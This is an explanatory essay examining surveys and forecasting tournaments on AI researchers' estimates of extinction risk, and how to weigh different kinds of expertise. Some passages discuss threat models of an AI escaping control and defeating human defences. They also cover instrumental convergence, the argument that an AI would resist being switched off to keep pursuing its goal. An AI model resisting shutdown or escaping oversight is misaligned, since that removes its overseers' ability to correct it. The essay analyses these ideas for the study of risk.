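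Other researchers sometimes reuse the question with different wording and respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience's median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60% range. The survey used the general AI Impacts question, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered a set of ranges instead of a blank for a number. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on existential risk, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains most of the tenfold gap between the two groups' medians, but with so many differences at once, nobody can say how much.

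Researchers can also make mistakes when they report their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match reality. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A scenario can be the closest match of the three and still not come true, so the two readings can differ greatly. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, noticed the error, and the institute agreed to correct the report.

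### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The UCL team asked its respondents this question between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and 3,718 of them wrote an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues first tried to sort the answers with software, but the results were unhelpful, so they did it by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then refined these into 51 codes and assigned up to three codes to each answer.

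The code for existential risk applied to 3.4% of answers, which is low, but so are the figures for every other category. The largest, malicious use by criminals or members of the public, applied to 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Almost nine in ten answers did not mention malicious use, but this does not mean that AI researchers consider AI-assisted crime unlikely.

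The 3.4% also excludes some answers that would fit the AI Impacts definition. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the team coded this separately as disempowerment, which covered 1.0% of answers. The codes for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and safety (1.6%) cover related subjects. These four codes and existential risk add up to 12.0%.

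One answer could have several codes, so the five codes together cover between 4% and 12% of answers, probably near the top of that range. Four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them, so few answers had more than one. With a similar overlap, the five codes would cover about 11%.

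Not all of that 11% is about catastrophe. One answer under alignment and control is about using AI for "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without knowing whether it shares our interests, which could describe a bank or a hospital. Conversely, an answer about terrorists using AI to design a virus would presumably count as malicious use, although it could lead to extinction. A reader who merges related codes to get a larger figure for existential risk should also merge the codes for misuse, which leaves misuse at least twice as common.

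Beliefs about the future of AI made some difference to what respondents worried about most. About half of the UCL respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, although the survey did not define AGI. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was a much more common answer among those who did not agree (10%) than among those who did (2%).

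O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence. The written answers support this as a description of what researchers were thinking about in the summer of 2024. But half of them called AGI inevitable, so the conclusion is hard to accept as a description of what they expect to happen.

### How 5% and 3% fit together

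Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and all are certain AI will spread misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction is 5%, but if they are asked only for their greatest worry, all 100 may well name misinformation, in which case none will name extinction.

Now take another 100 people, of whom three are sure that AI will kill everyone and 97 think this impossible. The three name extinction as their greatest worry, so the share is 3%, close to the UCL result, but the median probability is zero. So neither the share nor the median can be used to work out the other.

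A 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed that estimate and ranked their worries by expected harm would surely put extinction ahead of misinformation. So either researchers do not rank their worries this way, or many of those who say 5% do not fully believe it.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked about worries as well as probabilities. Of their respondents, 1,345 rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern.

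These respondents came from the same sample that gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. They also put misinformation first, so the contrast between the two surveys does not depend on AI Impacts having surveyed unusually fearful researchers.

This does not settle whether they meant the 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and that their data can't separate the two. Timing may also have mattered. The same survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so a respondent could expect most of the danger to come after the thirty years in question, whereas misinformation was already present.

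A journalist can fairly cite the UCL result as evidence that few AI researchers named extinction as their greatest worry in mid-2024, but not that the rest thought extinction impossible, or even improbable. The AI Impacts result also doesn't show that extinction is researchers' greatest worry about AI.

The UCL team went too far in one headline, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey asked only whether anything concerned researchers more than this threat, not whether the threat concerned them. Karanam, who did most of the coding, is more careful in the article and says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

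### The case against asking for numbers

The UCL team chose an open question partly because it objects to the AI Impacts approach. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction wrongly treats them as having special knowledge of the future. They also say that a forecast hides how uncertain and divided scientists are, and that AI Impacts respondents could not describe the risks in their own terms.

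Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. If no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. She does not claim the numbers are reliable, and says they should lead people to analyze the question more carefully, not to act on the numbers as they stand.

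The UCL team is right that AI researchers have no proven skill at this kind of forecast, and Grace and colleagues say so too. The complaint about hidden disagreement is weaker, because much of the disagreement is hidden only when someone quotes the median alone. The middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. In the question about long-run effects, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good outcome and the extremely bad one.

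Still, respondents who can only enter a single number can't show that they think the question makes no sense, or that they would as readily have written 1% as 20%. With the open question, a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction looks the same as one who has never thought about it, and the results also depend on how the coders separated categories such as "safety" and "existential risk".

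### Excited, concerned or both

Attitude surveys usually find that experts are more positive about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, draws on a survey of 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited.

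The specific concerns in the Pew report include job losses, inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of personal data, bias and weaker human connections, but not extinction. The results show that these experts were hopeful on the whole, but not how many of them thought a catastrophe was possible.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reports that respondents on average gave a 52% chance to the two good outcomes, 21% to the neutral one, and 27% to the two bad ones, including 9 points for "extremely bad". Someone with those average views could truthfully tell Pew that AI will probably have a positive effect.

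The Pew figures also depend on who was in the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. Pew did not weight the answers, because nobody has reliable statistics on who AI experts are. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, though an equal split would not be more accurate, since AI is a mostly male field.

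A single scale from excited to concerned also poorly captures people who have strong feelings in both directions. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard addressed this in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao and colleagues analysed perceived risks and benefits together using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

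| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were almost five times as likely as the public to be simply positive. But the largest group of scientists, twice the size of the positive one, expected AI to bring both large benefits and large risks. On Pew's scale, many such people would probably choose "equally concerned and excited", as would people who expect little of either. Similarly, the UCL survey found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, a figure that combines enthusiasts with people who see great danger and equal promise.

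When an attitude question does mention catastrophe, the result depends on how respondents understand one or two words. In the 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A linguist who put the chance at 5% could have called that plausible or implausible, so the 36% can't be converted into a probability. But it shows that even before ChatGPT came out, over a third of respondents were unwilling to dismiss the idea.

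### The AAAI survey and what has happened since

Critics of AI forecasts often cite a survey by AAAI (2025), the professional association that Dietterich once led. About a fifth of its 475 respondents were students. Some 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Given a choice, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

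Neither question was about extinction. Someone who doubts that scaling will lead to AGI may still expect AGI to come from a new method, and may consider it dangerous. The 76% also does not contradict the 51% of UCL respondents who called AGI inevitable, because the UCL question specified no method or date. The 77% who wanted an acceptable balance of risk and benefit could include both people who believe the risk is tiny and people who believe it is enormous.

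The 76% is also a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026, because AI systems have become far more capable since the survey. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the project between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The progress does not by itself prove the respondents wrong, because they were judging the approaches of the time, and developers have since changed both their methods and their scale. In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced a video in which members of the panel discussed the subject again, but a conversation among a few panellists can't show how the percentage has changed.

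Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports on a newer study, led by Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University, which also found technical experts more optimistic than the public. The experts gave more weight to benefits than to hazards. Like the Pew result, this finding is about the overall balance and is compatible with a small chance of disaster.

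### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The way a question is asked can greatly change the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports an experiment run alongside a forecasting tournament. It asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. When people answered in the usual way, as a percentage, the median was 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

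Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer is 750,000 times smaller. By that answer, the end of humanity is fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example. The experimenters changed both the examples and the answer format, so the result does not show which mattered more. It also does not show which answer was closer to what people believed. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may have raised them, since the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100.

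The public's 5% is also the AI researchers' median. If the researchers' figure depended on the format as much as the public's does, we could learn almost nothing about the risk from it. Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to think it doesn't depend on the format that much.

The experiment undermines her argument that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. The college graduates could also have entered 0 or 1, but their median was 5%, while similar people who answered in odds gave a minuscule figure. Perhaps many people use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

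Her point about the other answers is better. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more. If those who answered "5%" meant something far below 1%, many researchers would put the risk at 10% or above and hardly any would put it near 5%, which would be odd. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. And if examples of rare events made people lower their estimates, she would expect lower numbers from the respondents who had thought most about the subject, but theirs were higher (though they may have thought about it more because they were worried).

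The way a question is put affects AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible after fixed numbers of years. The first method gave 17 years and the second gave 34. Asking about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, which ought to be nearly the same thing, moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116.

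These effects are large, but much smaller than the one in the experiment. Switching between years and probabilities changed the researchers' answers by a factor of two, and switching from tasks to occupations changed them by a factor of about four. Across the extinction questions, the highest mean was about twice the lowest. The AI experts in Karger's tournament, who spent months on their forecasts, gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by 2100, which is also far above one in millions.

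None of these researchers took part in the experiment, and none of the AI Impacts versions asked for odds or showed examples of rare events. To test whether the effect carries over, someone would have to give half of a large sample of AI researchers the percentage question and the other half the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until then, 5% is best read as "unlikely, but too likely to ignore". The questions are too crude to separate 5% from 2% or 10%. In 2019, another team asked researchers from two of the leading conferences much the same question about long-run effects, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%.

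## Deciding what kind of expertise counts

The AI researchers whose median answer was 5% know a lot about building AI systems. But their answer also depends on how well people could defend themselves against such a system and how governments behave in an emergency, and few of the researchers have studied either.

### Four questions inside one estimate

For AI to cause an existential catastrophe by escaping human control, somebody must build a very capable system, its developers must fail to control it, it must be able to defeat human defences, and institutions must fail to respond in time. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, then

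P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(not controlled) × P(defeats defences) × P(institutions fail)

Someone who assigns these steps probabilities of 80%, 30%, 40% and 50% gets an overall probability of 4.8%, close to the familiar survey answer. Different people have expertise in each step.

| Question | Whose work bears on it |
|---|---|
| Will anyone build very capable AI? | AI researchers, chip and energy specialists, economists who study investment |
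| Will its developers be able to control it? | AI safety specialists, machine-learning engineers, people who test AI systems |
| Could it defeat human defences? | Specialists in computer security, infectious disease and war |
| Will institutions respond in time? | Political scientists, historians, regulators, diplomats |

No profession appears in every row. Grace and colleagues claim only that the people they surveyed know the technology and how it has developed well enough to make "educated guesses" about what comes next. That is a good reason to ask them the question in the top row, but a weaker reason to ask them the questions in the bottom two.

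Knowing the probability of one step narrows the overall estimate surprisingly little. If an engineer is right that the chance of very capable AI is 80%, but could be persuaded of anything from 10% to 90% on each of the three other steps, the engineer's overall estimate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 58%.

Dividing the question can also mislead. People tend to judge each step on its own, but an AI that has already got past its developers' controls is probably more capable than most, and so more likely to get past other defences too. Anyone who forgets this will underestimate the probability of several steps, and therefore the overall risk. The four steps also leave out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with an AI they control. For those, the second question becomes whether anyone with access would want to cause one, which is a question for criminologists and intelligence analysts.

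### Practising a field and being able to discuss it

Few people can work in four fields, but many can follow a conversation in several. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. They drew the distinction from their own field, where sociologists who study physicists have to learn to talk about physics but rarely do physics themselves.

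Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists needed to know how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. Local farmers knew this, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributing experts. For the farmers' knowledge to be useful, someone on the scientists' side had to learn enough about sheep to understand it, but the farmers did not need to learn radiation science.

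Scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their specialism, where Collins and Evans group them with the general public. On this view, a Turing Award winner's opinion about whether governments would shut down a dangerous AI deserves the same weight as any other well-read citizen's.

People who lead large scientific projects are in between. They can't do most of the work they coordinate, but many have done similar work and know what it involves. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise. A safety specialist who used to train AI models has this kind of expertise about the models that others now train.

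Anyone who combines answers to all four questions needs at least interactional expertise in each. Collins and Evans argue that only people who have learned to talk to another group of experts can take responsibility for combining that group's knowledge with their own. This favors generalists, provided they consult the specialists.

The distinction can't settle whether AI safety is a sound field, because people can be highly skilled in an unsound one, such as astrology. Collins and Evans treat the soundness of a field as a separate question and admit they have little to say about it. They tentatively suggest asking whether a body of expertise is continuous with established science. Work on testing and supervising current AI models easily meets this standard, since it uses the same methods as the rest of machine learning. General arguments about how any superintelligent system would behave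 are further from established science, and critics mostly target these arguments.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to choose between rival experts when they can't judge the arguments themselves: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what qualifications and ratings they have, what interests might distort their views, and how often they have been right before.

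An engineer might say that people could always switch a dangerous AI off. A safety specialist might reply that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. A listener may be unable to tell who is right, but can notice whether each can answer the other's objections. Goldman treats a consistent advantage in such exchanges as a sign of greater expertise, though not proof. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because people can learn them without gaining expertise in the subject.

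Counting experts is less useful than it looks. Goldman shows this by comparing how likely experts are to hold a view if it is true with how likely they are to hold it if it is false. For two experts, X and Y, who agree, the strength of the evidence is

[P(X agrees, if true) ÷ P(X agrees, if false)] × [P(Y agrees, if true and X agrees) ÷ P(Y agrees, if false and X agrees)]

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20% likely, and X is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. X's agreement should raise the reader's estimate to 33%. Agreement from Y, who is equally reliable and independent of X, should raise it further to 50%. But if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 33%. This is true even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or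 wrong.

If a hundred safety specialists all learned the case for catastrophe from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be. The same is true of a hundred engineers who dismiss the case because LeCun does. A specialist who starts from someone else's argument does add some evidence if they look for objections its author missed and still agree.

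Qualifications show that other experts in a field consider someone competent in that field. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that an engineer can build AI systems, but universities don't test whether people can predict human extinction. To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding, because agreement within the field is then very weak evidence for an outsider. AI engineering and AI safety both compete for funding, so both need to be checked for such biases.

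Goldman thinks past success may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Predictions of extinction can't be checked this way, so an assessor's record has to come from other, smaller predictions.

Applied to three typical judges, the two sets of ideas give roughly this result:

| Judge | Can do | Best reason to trust them | Main gap |
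|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Train and run AI systems | Their systems visibly work | Defences and institutions; often safety research too |
| AI safety specialist | Test AI systems and study how to control them | They have met the usual objections many times | Defences and institutions; many share the same sources |
| Forecaster | Turn mixed evidence into probabilities | Scores on questions that have been resolved | Knows each subject second-hand; no score on anything like extinction |

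Someone who wants to know whether control methods work should start with the safety specialist and then see how the engineer responds. Of the three, only the forecaster ordinarily combines evidence from several subjects, which is useful for estimating the overall probability, but that estimate depends on which specialists the forecaster has listened to.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, who calls his own conclusions "decidedly mixed". The paper agrees that laypeople do badly when they try to settle a technical dispute themselves, but also doubts that choosing between the experts reliably gives them a better-justified belief.

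### Field's survey of 111 experts

Engineers and safety specialists may disagree because one side doesn't know the other's arguments. Severin Field (2025) investigated this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also invited participants in ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study, and they account for most of the safety researchers in the sample. About 10% of the people he emailed replied, and 111 took part.

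Of these, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. Those percentages can't come from 111 people, but they exactly fit 86, which would mean only eight safety researchers. The averages Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

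| Idea | Meaning | Knew it at least fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
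| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

At least 37% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, since that many knew at least a little about it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had "heard of" it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

He also asked about four terms from ordinary machine learning, and 43% of participants had either never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which most machine-learning engineers do in some form whenever they train a model. So people can know an idea well without recognising its name. This may also be true of instrumental convergence, since 51% of participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives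 for self-preservation and control.

Participants then rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 interviews with AI researchers. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, AIs develop drives of their own and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety.

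Participants do not divide neatly into these two clusters of opinion. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements. They could reasonably think that the danger is real but exaggerated by the people who warn about it most loudly.

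The disagreement was widest between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. Safety researchers also agreed more that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57, compared with 2.40 and 2.29), so the groups already differ on the first of the four questions.

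Field's main finding is that the people least familiar with safety ideas worried least. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, a weak link that accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

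Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But he also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. If gaps in knowledge count against the sceptics' views, they also count against the views of the most concerned.

### Why the least familiar might worry least

Learning the arguments may make people worry, as Field suggests. But people who already worry may be more likely to read about AI safety. Or newcomers to some workplaces may pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from their colleagues.

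Prior worry alone could produce Field's result, even if learning about scalable oversight changed nobody's mind. For example, out of 100 researchers, 35 might think we can always turn AIs off and 65 might doubt it. If the doubters are more curious about the subject, 20 of them might look up scalable oversight, compared with only 4 of the others.

| | Know the idea | Do not know it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
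| Think we can always turn AIs off | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| Doubt it | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Share who think we can | 17% | 41% | 35% |

The bottom row is almost identical to Field's 15% and 41%, although reading had no effect on anyone.

Spending time with the same people could also explain much of the weaker correlation. The seven safety researchers scored about 1.8 points lower than the academics and industry researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. If they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, those seven people alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 in a sample of 86, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 79. Field's correlations appear to include the safety researchers, and recalculating them without those seven people would be an easy check.

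The much larger AI Impacts survey also found that people who had thought more about the subject were more concerned, but it can't show whether the thinking or the concern came first either.

Field's survey also included an experiment on the effect of learning. He randomly assigned each participant a short text and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it. Three texts were warnings by AI researcher Stuart Russell, computer scientist Bill Joy and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

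Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews resist change, but the experiment was too small and too brief to show that. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes. Even if a month of study would change many minds, this experiment could easily have missed the effect. Some readers, though, took in an argument and rejected it, including one who complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph".

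The Harvard event on existential risk also surveyed its audience before and after. But those people had chosen to attend, so even a large shift in their views would be weak evidence about researchers who would not have attended.

A better study would recruit AI researchers without mentioning risk, pay them well, and test their understanding of the ideas instead of asking how familiar they feel. It would randomly assign them to spend several hours reading the best arguments for serious risk, the best arguments against it, or material on an unrelated technical subject, and question them again after six months. If learning raises concern, the group that read the case for risk should end up more worried than the group that read the unrelated material. Detecting an average shift of 0.3 points on Field's scale would take roughly 250 people in each group.

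The researchers could test for prior worry by offering everyone further reading afterwards and seeing whether those who were worried at the start take more of it. They could test for the influence of colleagues by following new doctoral students in different laboratories. If colleagues are responsible, students in the same laboratory should become more alike in vocabulary and concern, and knowing more of the ideas than one's labmates should make little difference to how concerned a student is.

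Even a clear effect of learning would not prove the arguments right. People who study epidemics probably worry more about them, with good reason, but people who study astrology probably also trust horoscopes more, which isn't justified. Some participants should therefore read the case against serious risk, to see whether well-informed people move towards one side or towards whatever they last read.

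### The certainty trough

Some critics reverse the point about familiarity, arguing that the people who know a technology best are the least sure about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie introduced a general pattern, the certainty trough, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance that drew on 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and defence officials. He returned to the pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (1998), where he calls it an oversimplification to expect that the closer people are to a technology, the more confident they are in it. The people who make the technology know its faults and are fairly uncertain. People one step away, such as managers and users committed to it, are the most confident, while outsiders with no stake in it are also uncertain. The name refers to the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

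Collins and Evans use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for a similar effect in science. Scientists involved in a dispute constantly hear each other's objections. Their colleagues in other specialisms hear a shortened account of the dispute, and anyone who has to act on the result needs a yes or a no, so small doubts get left out.

The pattern has exceptions. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers, and found that makers and users were hard to tell apart because several groups contributed to each model. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings, so people close to a technology may be too confident in it as well.

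O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL say their survey supports "distance lends enchantment" in AI and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their published results do not show this. They found a wide range of worries, but a group can disagree widely while each member is sure of their own view. They also mainly compared researchers with the public, whereas the trough depends on people in between, such as executives, investors and commentators.

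One comparison goes against the trough. When asked whether companies should be free to train AI on publicly available text and images, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. This is weak evidence, because the question is about policy and the public may be too far from the research to test the idea.

The team could better test whether closeness to AI brings uncertainty by using data it already has. Its survey asked respondents how much their job involves AI and whether they agree that AGI is inevitable, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. If closeness brings uncertainty, that middle answer should be most common among those who work mostly on AI. This would still be a rough test, because someone may choose the middle answer out of indifference or because the survey did not define AGI.

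For existential risk, it is also unclear who counts as close. MacKenzie's engineers could examine the errors of existing guidance systems, but nobody has worked on a superintelligent AI. In Field's survey, the safety researchers gave the firmest answers about turning AIs off. Their average of 1.29 means that most of them strongly disagreed with the statement. A critic could say that they are one step away from the engineers who build the systems, which is where MacKenzie would expect too much confidence. The safety researchers could reply that the engineers are the ones a step away, because control is what safety researchers study.

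## Checking past accuracy and whether debate changes minds

Forecasters can offer something that few engineers or safety specialists have, which is a score on earlier predictions. Scores became attractive because credentials turned out to guarantee so little. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he began to wonder what "expert" meant, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

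In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year contest in predicting geopolitical and economic events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2%, the original superforecasters, and had them work in teams. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that these teams won easily, even against the agencies' own analysts, and that subject expertise was not the main difference between good and bad forecasters. Mellers and her colleagues found that the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck can't explain their results.

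### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

A common way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One score means little, but over hundreds of questions the better forecasters get lower scores overall.

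Checking past accuracy doesn't work for forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if it doesn't, we learn very little. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2101, the first person gave that outcome a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.62%. After more than seventy years of waiting, a reader who began evenly split between the two should favour the lower figure by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

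Accuracy on smaller predictions is evidence of accuracy on existential risk only if forecasting skill carries over, and superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, over periods of up to about two years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find good short-range questions to use as substitutes.

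AI forecasting programs have the same difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers still have to find out how quickly their performance drops on other kinds of question, such as conditional questions about what would happen if something else happened first.

### The 2022 tournament

Despite those doubts, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (The summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two totals, although its own tables count 88 superforecasters.)

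The experts were volunteers. The institute contacted universities, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and screened the people who applied. One call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long taken AI risk seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

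Over four stages, participants wrote down forecasts and reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. They couldn't wait for answers to questions about dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which each person predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever came closest scored best.

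A catastrophe again meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Participants estimated the probability of each from AI and, separately, from any cause. Hadshar reports the figures for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those for all causes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
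|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' estimate of extinction from AI is 3%, so quoting 6% doubles it and quoting 12% quadruples it. The rows also draw on different experts, since about 30 AI experts produced the figures for AI, while experts in several fields produced those for all causes.

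None of the rows counts permanent disempowerment, so the experts' 3% can't be compared directly with the 5% from AI Impacts, which includes it.

The superforecasters still considered AI an important threat, despite their low figures. They thought it about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

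Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so an article should not present these figures as what experts think now.

### Four months of argument

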